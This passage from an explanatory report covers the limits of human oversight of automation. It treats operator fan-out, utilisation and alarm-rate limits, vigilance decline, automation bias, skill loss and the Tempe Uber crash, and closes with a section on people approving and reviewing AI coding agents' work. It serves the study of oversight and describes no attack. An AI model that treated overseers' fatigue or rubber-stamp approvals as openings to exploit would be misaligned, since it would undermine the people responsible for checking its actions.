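| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The same person could keep nine planning robots busy in an easy maze but only five in a harder one, so fan-out depends on the task as much as on the robot. The low-resolution display, which forced people to scroll around the maze, reduced the planning robots' fan-out by about a fifth, although the robots had not changed.

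Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time, because most of it happens in the operator's head. They instead estimated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, then checked whether the estimate stayed constant across robots that shared an interface. It did in the first two tests, but not with scrolling, where the simple robots needed more effort than the others. Very fast simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, which means a person could not keep even one moving. The equation is therefore a fair approximation except when one machine takes nearly all of someone's attention. Interaction time also probably rises with the number of robots, because it includes checking which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing.

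Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second kind of delay to a loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what will happen next). They add both delays to the interaction time in the denominator. If the robots in the earlier example wait two minutes on average, their fan-out drops from 15 to 28/(2 + 2) + 1 = 8.

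Cummings and Mitchell used data from a simulator in which one person supervised four highly autonomous drones attacking air defences. Including waiting times in the formula lowered the predicted number of drones a person could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because of failures to notice problems. Even when the operator only had to handle exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Greater autonomy can therefore reduce interactions without proportionally increasing how many machines a person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell describe even the corrected formula as an upper limit rather than an accurate forecast.

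### The 70% ceiling

Engineers often quote 70% utilisation as the upper limit for an operator. Cummings and Mitchell write that operators who are busy more than 70% of the time perform significantly worse, and cite three earlier studies. The idea goes back at least to 1978, when David Schmidt applied a queueing model to simulations of air traffic control and found that delays climbed rapidly as utilisation rose from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found a similar decline in performance among people redirecting missiles in flight.

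The agreement between these studies is some evidence for a limit in that region, at least for simulated tasks with short deadlines. The same number may not apply to a person reading an AI agent's computer code or a scan. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of interaction. An overseer who handles 30 one-minute queries in an hour and one who spends half an hour on a single investigation are both at 50% utilisation, but the first has to switch context 30 times, and the second leaves everything else unattended for half an hour.

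Busy time is also hard to observe. Software can record when an overseer opens and closes a request, but not whether they are still thinking about it afterwards. Measured utilisation may also include work people find for themselves. In an MIT simulation that gave operators very little to do, their utilisation settled well above what the task required. Measured utilisation of 40% therefore doesn't prove that the system required 40%, and low utilisation doesn't protect against the inattention that comes with a dull job.

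### Twelve agents and one overseer

A simple model shows what high utilisation does to waiting times. Twelve AI agents each send a request every 30 minutes on average, and one overseer takes an average of 2 minutes to answer each. Requests arrive at 24 an hour and the overseer can answer 30, so utilisation is 0.8. In the basic queueing model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the mean wait before the overseer starts on a request is

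mean wait = answer time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation) = 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 minutes

| Agents | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 2.3 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A 70% ceiling allows ten agents, since eleven would take the overseer to 73%. Going from twelve agents to ten halves the mean wait, and the share of requests that wait longer than 20 minutes falls even more, from about one in nine to about one in forty. Waits grow at an increasing rate as the overseer's workload rises, with no sudden change at 70%, so the right ceiling depends on how much harm an agent can do while it waits.

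The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that answer times vary widely around 2 minutes, with many short answers and a few long ones. If every answer took exactly 2 minutes, the mean wait would be 4 minutes instead of 8. The model also assumes that one person answers requests in order of arrival, always working at the same speed, without breaks or mistakes, and that no request expires. These last assumptions overstate how well an overseer would perform, because a real person facing a long queue may speed up by checking less.

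The model also assumes that agents keep working and sending requests while earlier requests are waiting. If each agent instead sits idle until it gets an answer, the queue can never hold more than one request per agent. With 30 minutes of work between an answer and the next request, the mean wait for twelve agents is a little under 3 minutes.

The difference matters most during a fault. Suppose one triples the number of requests to 72 an hour, and agents do not stop to wait for answers. The overseer answers 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 42 an hour. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour will wait about 84 minutes. If the fault ends then, the overseer can work through only six backlogged requests an hour, so clearing the backlog takes seven hours. With ten agents, the same one-hour fault leaves a backlog of 30 requests, which takes three hours to clear. The 70% ceiling would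 have more than halved the recovery time, although it would not have prevented the overload.

If the agents stop, the queue can never exceed twelve, but the overseer is almost constantly busy and each agent is idle more than half the time. Stopping may be safe for software that drafts reports, but it can itself be a hazard for cars, as it was in the San Francisco power cut. The requests in that case were also far from independent.

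### Alarm limits and the Milford Haven explosion

Process control, the running of plants such as refineries, has numerical limits on demands for an operator's attention. An accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 strongly influenced these limits. A thunderstorm disturbed the plant, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. A valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. Hydrocarbons overflowed into the flare system, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes escaped and exploded. The blast injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage.

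In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every two or three seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that there were too many alarms, that the company had prioritised them poorly, and that the displays did not help operators see what was happening. Almost everything had an alarm, and the operators could not pick out the few that would have explained the problem.

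The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international IEC 62682 in 2014. Their figures are recommended targets for each operator.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, acceptable | Under 1 alarm in 10 minutes | About 1 in 10 minutes |
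| Normal running, manageable | 1 in 5 minutes | At most about 2 in 10 minutes |
| Normal running, too many | Over 1 a minute | No separate figure |
| Plant upset | Under 10 in the first 10 minutes is manageable, 20 to 100 is hard to cope with, and over 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes should happen in less than about 1% of periods |

Shared equally, the Milford Haven alarms came to 125 per operator in ten minutes, a rate EEMUA calls excessive. Floods like this one show up in the separate figure for upsets but would be hidden in a monthly average.

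Under ISA-18.2, a signal counts as an alarm only if it requires a timely response. By that definition, each request from the twelve AI agents is an alarm. The requests arrive at a rate of four every ten minutes, twice the manageable maximum. A 70% ceiling on utilisation would allow ten agents, but they would still send more than three requests every ten minutes. Keeping to two would mean using six agents, with the supervisor's utilisation at 40%.

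The two limits differ because an alarm rate counts interruptions regardless of how long each takes, while utilisation adds up the time. Refinery operators also have to run the plant and do other work, so their alarm limit leaves room for that. An overseer who only answers two-minute requests could perhaps handle more of them. But if each request took 15 minutes to investigate, the overseer couldn't keep up with even one every ten minutes.

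### Remote staff and driverless vehicles

Public debate about driverless cars has focused on a simpler number, the ratio of vehicles to remote staff. Waymo had roughly 43 vehicles for each agent on duty in February 2026. China's transport ministry set a much lower limit in its December 2023 guidance, at three fully driverless taxis per remote safety operator. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says that China has since loosened this requirement, and cites Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input.

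The ratio shows that one person cannot continuously drive 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could receive at most 84 seconds of an agent's attention per hour on average. But the ratio does not show how much of that time the cars use. If each request takes ten seconds, an agent with 43 cars is busy 12% of the time when each car makes one request per hour, and 72% of the time when each makes six. An outsider who knew only the ratio could not tell whether the team had room for an emergency.

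All seven companies that Senator Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's reply to the senator listed the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it gave the number of agents and the size of the fleet. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gave neither the number of remote specialists nor the frequency of requests for the company's driverless trucks, saying only that the frequency "varies". He did disclose that shifts last 12 hours, while May Mobility's specialists work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Staff at two companies with the same ratio of operators to vehicles could therefore be in quite different condition by the end of the day.

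In November 2023, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles and that a vehicle was receiving remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Multiplying the number of vehicles per assistant by the share of time each vehicle was receiving help gives a utilisation of 30% to 80%. The range is wide and the figures are the company's own averages, but an outsider can at least use them to ask whether the upper end was safe.

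A count of requests would overstate the number that agents answer, because Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before an agent answers. The count may overstate agents' work by less, if they have already started looking at a request when the car withdraws it. Waymo also says that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that it judges agents on correctness and handling time. The company therefore has the data for a proper workload estimate.

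Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes the most direct use of such data in its letter. It monitors the utilisation of its remote staff across centres in real time. When necessary, it brings in more staff, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Zoox does not state the utilisation level at which it acts or how often it has done so. The last option is important because a company can usually take cars out of service faster than it can train people. However, removing cars reduces demand on staff only if the cars can reach a safe place without adding to the queue.

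## How do people fail when they monitor automation?

A limit on utilisation or alarm rates protects an overseer's time, but overseers with plenty of time miss failures too. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced the problem to how engineers divide the work. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operators' two main remaining tasks are to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it isn't. People find it hard to keep watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade when a machine does the daily work, and operators usually have to do it when something is already wrong with the plant and it needs better control than usual.

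Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a system that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the computer weighs more factors and decides faster than a person, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when the company had automated because human judgement was inadequate. Her paper draws on earlier studies of process plants and aircraft and contains no new experiment. Later researchers have tested many of its claims, with mixed results.

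### The decline of vigilance

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and pressed a key when they saw an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

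Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results are milder, since his volunteers still caught most of the signals in the second hour. Even so, a safety analysis that applied the catch rate of the first half-hour to a whole shift would underestimate the misses by almost half. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of watching, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

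Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines during a long watch. Some think sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, while others think a dull task fails to hold attention, which drifts to other thoughts. Both explanations support shorter watches, but the case for giving the overseer more engaging work rests mainly on the second.

### Complacency under reliable automation

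An overseer can also stop checking a system because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine alternated.

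People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was, so boredom can't be the whole explanation for missed failures. A better explanation is that busy people take attention away from whatever seems to need it least. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such experiments, also treats attention as central. It concludes that both experts and beginners are susceptible, and that simple practice does not fix the problem.

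The word "complacency" implies that the overseer is at fault, which Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed in 2000. If a routine fails once a month, checking it every minute would waste time, and even someone checking at the ideal rate would miss some failures. On their view, an investigator should call an overseer complacent only after showing that the overseer checked less often than the known failure rate warranted. A missed failure isn't enough to show this, though a log of what the overseer looked at might be.

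### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. One group had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

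The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who never had one. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. But students did worse with the aid in the dozen cases where it was wrong, and those were the cases where they could contribute to safety. An organisation that looked only at average performance would miss this and could reasonably buy the aid.

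Medical professionals make similar errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

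*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice from a large language model on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% with sound advice and 73% with flawed advice. No group worked without AI, so the experiment does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

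Results from routine use can look much better. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and did 44% fewer readings. If reliance on the software had made them overlook many cancers, more cancers should have caused symptoms between screenings. Results published in January 2026 showed no such increase, with 1.55 of these cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. A safety argument needs both kinds of evidence, because the laboratory studies show what happens when the advice is wrong and the trial shows the net effect of a system that is usually right.

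### Ability and readiness to object

An overseer who lets bad outputs through may be unable to recognise them, or may recognise something odd and hesitate to object. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of wartime radar research, separates these possibilities by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of bad outputs to which the overseer objects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs to which they object. From these, an analyst calculates

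ability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

reluctance to object: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one overseer objects to 84% of bad outputs and 16% of good ones, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. A colleague objects to 50% of bad outputs and 2.3% of good ones. The colleague also has a d′ of 2 but a c of 1, so the two are equally able to tell good from bad, and the colleague needs stronger evidence before speaking up.

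The rarer errors are, the less often a sensible overseer objects. To minimise the total harm from mistakes, the overseer should set c to (ln β)/d′, where β is the number of good outputs per bad one, multiplied by the harm of a needless objection relative to that of a missed error. The table applies this formula to 10,000 hypothetical outputs, of which 100 are bad.

| Overseer | Bad outputs caught, of 100 | Good outputs challenged, of 9,900 |
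|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, no leaning either way | 84 | About 1,570 |
| d′ = 2, treats a missed error as 50 times as costly as a needless objection | 74 | About 890 |
| d′ = 2, treats both mistakes as equally costly | 10 | About 5 |
| d′ = 1, same number of needless objections as the second row | 37 | About 890 |

An overseer with d′ = 2 who treats missed errors and needless objections as equally bad misses 90 of the 100 errors, even when making as few wrong judgements as that ability allows. An employer who complains about every needless objection therefore encourages overseers to let errors through. Telling overseers to be more careful leads them to catch more errors, but also to raise hundreds more objections, each of which takes time to resolve. To catch more errors without raising so many more objections, overseers need to be better at telling errors from correct cases. Better information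 or more time for each case might help.

In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe measured how the rarity of cancer affects radiologists' ability to detect it. They mixed 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those 50 cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 scans in a separate session, where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12%. The sessions differed in other ways, since readers in the second knew they were in an experiment, but the result fits the theory that people miss targets more often when they are rare.

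When errors are rare, overseers can also become less able to catch them. Bainbridge argued that the knowledge an operator needs develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. An overseer who meets one real error a month gets little practice or feedback. The organisation also learns little about how well the overseer catches errors. If a team reviews 5,000 outputs and catches three of the five bad ones, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

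The theory takes as given the evidence that an overseer has seen. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges, so they could have caught every wrong instruction by reading the gauges and believing them. Low measured ability can therefore mean that an overseer isn't checking, even if they would do well on a written test.

### Disuse after false alarms

Alarm systems, like overseers, involve a trade-off between misses and false alarms, and designers usually set them to avoid misses. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of faults and 5% of normal outputs, and one output in a thousand is faulty. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags about 10 real faults and 500 normal outputs. About 98% of its alarms are false, so someone who ignores every alarm will usually be right. Researchers call this neglect of a useful system *disuse*, or the "cry wolf" effect.

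An automated aid that often gives false alarms can hurt people's performance more than one that often misses failures. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found this in a 2007 laboratory experiment in which people did a tracking task while an imperfect aid monitored for system failures. When the aid was prone to false alarms, people responded less readily to its alarms. They also trusted it less when it was silent, so they checked more.

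The evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Jessica Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in 2017 and found that each additional reminder in a patient's visit made the clinician about 30% less likely to accept one. But when Wickens and colleagues analysed some 500 collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres in 2009, they found no cry-wolf effect, although almost half the alerts were false. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They were already following the traffic and could see whether an alert made sense, which someone who relies entirely on the alarm can't do.

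### Losing track of the situation

To take over from automation, an operator needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in lacks that feel and may have to act on minimal information.

Driving studies have found both a loss of awareness and a delay in taking back control. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other things while the car drove itself had worse situation awareness than manual drivers. The length of the delay depends on what researchers measure. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, though the averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost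 20. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. A requirement that measured only the time until drivers touched the wheel would miss most of that recovery.

If automation removes people from the task, more automation should make its failures harder to handle. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or extended to later stages. More automation was associated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a failure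 (−0.34) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29). Reported workload also fell, but the decrease was not statistically significant. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

Researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The evidence that more automation leads to worse performance when the automation fails is limited. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and in four of those, performance did not get worse as automation increased.

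Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepted that the degree of automation made no difference in that study but argued that the study did not properly test what happens when automation fails. The dispute is partly about method, since Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict performance in a complex plant. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

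Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also went beyond simple laboratory tasks, using a railway signalling simulation. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This result conflicts with the lumberjack effect less than it first appears to, because a disruption to traffic need not be a failure of the automation. For a safety analysis, it is safest to treat harm after failures as a serious possibility, which a developer should test for on the actual system with the people who will run it. The correlation of −0.34 is too uncertain to predict results in a new setting.

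### Loss of skill

Unlike attention, which can recover after a break, a lost skill has to be relearned. Bainbridge expected physical control skills to deteriorate without use, so that an experienced operator who had spent years monitoring would become an inexperienced one. They might overcorrect and then struggle to tell whether the process or their own control was at fault. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire.

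The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

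This drop is consistent with skill loss, but the study was observational, and other changes may have contributed. When the same centres did use AI in the later period, the rate was 25.3%, also lower than before. If the AI was helping at all, something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as the mix of patients. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more hurried.

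Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. People who oversee AI systems need the same kind of diagnostic skill.

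People may also never acquire the skill they need to monitor automation. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group was not significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who simply had it write the code. The experiment measured only one short session, so it can't show whether the gap would last.

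Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and contend that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They add that developers often train models on human feedback, so overseers' poor judgements could feed back into the systems they oversee. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work. It is not yet known whether months of full-time oversight have the same effect.

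### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash shows how several of these failures can combine in one design.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous path, so it could not predict where she was going. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it recognized that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake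 violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the driver was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the driver to do so. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The design therefore left the driver to notice the hazard without help, on a familiar route, in a car that usually drove without trouble. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked back at the road about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

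Uber had also removed several supports. Its setup disabled the Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking and driver-alertness monitor while Uber's own software was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the rest. Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to handle data, until it cut the crew to one in the autumn of 2017. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings to check whether drivers were paying attention.

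The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her inattention was serious, but research going back to Mackworth had made it foreseeable that some driver would eventually stop watching the road.

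### How far training and warnings help

The EU's AI Act expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which raises the question of whether awareness reduces it. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students did the flying task alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, which said they could verify the aid's output. Others were told they must verify it, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

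Learning about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. Even the best-trained students therefore followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second person had no significant effect on either kind of error. The second person also had arithmetic to do, just as a co-pilot has other duties, so the result does not rule out a benefit from a colleague whose only job is to watch. But it is a reason not to assume that two reviewers who share a screen will catch twice as many errors as one.

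*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but Skitka's students did improve. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without the training.

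People may learn more from experiencing automation failures than from being warned about them. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to failures of a diagnostic aid during practice and only told others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people detected failures better when the automation's reliability varied, which also suggests that people stay alert when they have seen automation perform poorly. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure during operation, because operators would stop trusting the system. Practice in a simulator avoids this problem, as long as trainees know that failures are more frequent there than in real work.

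To counter skill loss, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that would be absurd. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving instead of set responses to particular faults. Operators need more of this training as the automation improves, because they rarely have to intervene and so get almost no practice on the job.

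## What happens when people must approve and check the work of AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents often have too much to do, unlike the volunteers in Mackworth's vigilance experiment, who had almost nothing to do between signals. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. It may ask its user for permission every few minutes and then hand over more work than the user has time to read. Most of the field evidence comes from software development, where agents are most common and company systems record who approved what.

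### Prompts, output and alerts

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a payments program. The agent reads the code, then stops at a *permission prompt*, a request to approve one action such as installing a package or deleting a folder. The developer has to judge whether the action is safe from a line or two of text, often without having followed the twenty steps before it. When the agent finishes, it opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code that a colleague normally reads before anyone merges it. A separate monitoring program may also flag one of the agent's actions as suspicious, and someone has to find out whether the alert is real.

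Approving and checking an agent's work falls to different people at different times. The user answers the permission prompts, a colleague reviews the code hours or days later, and a security team may sort the alerts. Reducing one person's work can therefore increase another's. An agent that never asks for permission saves its user time, but it leaves every doubtful choice for the reviewer to find.

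People also have to manage agents. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used a language model to estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed to do the agents' work by hand. METR told the model to exclude time people spent configuring agents and managing their sessions, because that was "work that wouldn't exist without AI". A company that counts such work as output will overstate what it gets from its agents.

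### How people answer permission prompts

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many requests for approval. Anthropic gave it as a reason for changing the permission system of its coding agent, Claude Code. In an engineering post, *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the company reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts.

A 93% approval rate is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it. If 93% of the proposed actions were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share. To detect fatigue, a researcher would need to know what share of harmful actions people approve and whether that share rises during a session.

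In a February 2026 study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

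The two changes are consistent, because someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch and step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users therefore still supervise, but they now have to notice problems without a prompt, which people do badly when a system is usually right. The study doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Some of the difference may also arise because people who found the tool unreliable gave up on it early.

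Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so many people now have enough exposure to feel any effects of long periods of approving an agent's work.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use agents more heavily than almost anyone. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with employees ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, usage data, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

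At a ratio of six hours of agent work to each hour an employee works, someone with a 40-hour week is responsible for 240 hours of agent work. Four hours of checking a week would allow one minute for each of those hours. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. Employees respond with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor their agents.

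Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months, according to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. The figure counts sessions, not human hours, so it doesn't show that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. Neely's definition of meta-work also includes writing standing instructions, which may reduce how many questions agents ask later.

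Sources disagree about what another widely repeated figure, 80%, measures. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that Claude spends about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that people cause 80% of session delays. The first claim means that agents are idle most of the time, while the second could be true even if they are hardly ever idle. Neely adds that if the clock keeps running overnight, a person who goes home to sleep is counted as a bottleneck. Neither version shows that anyone is overloaded. The figure does show where pressure to approve quickly comes from, because a manager can see an idle agent on a dashboard but can't easily see a careless approval.

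These figures come from one company and describe its own product. The company benefits if agents look productive, so it has more reason to exaggerate their productivity than to exaggerate how much attention they need.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened, using 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

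Developers reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
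| Reviewed with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

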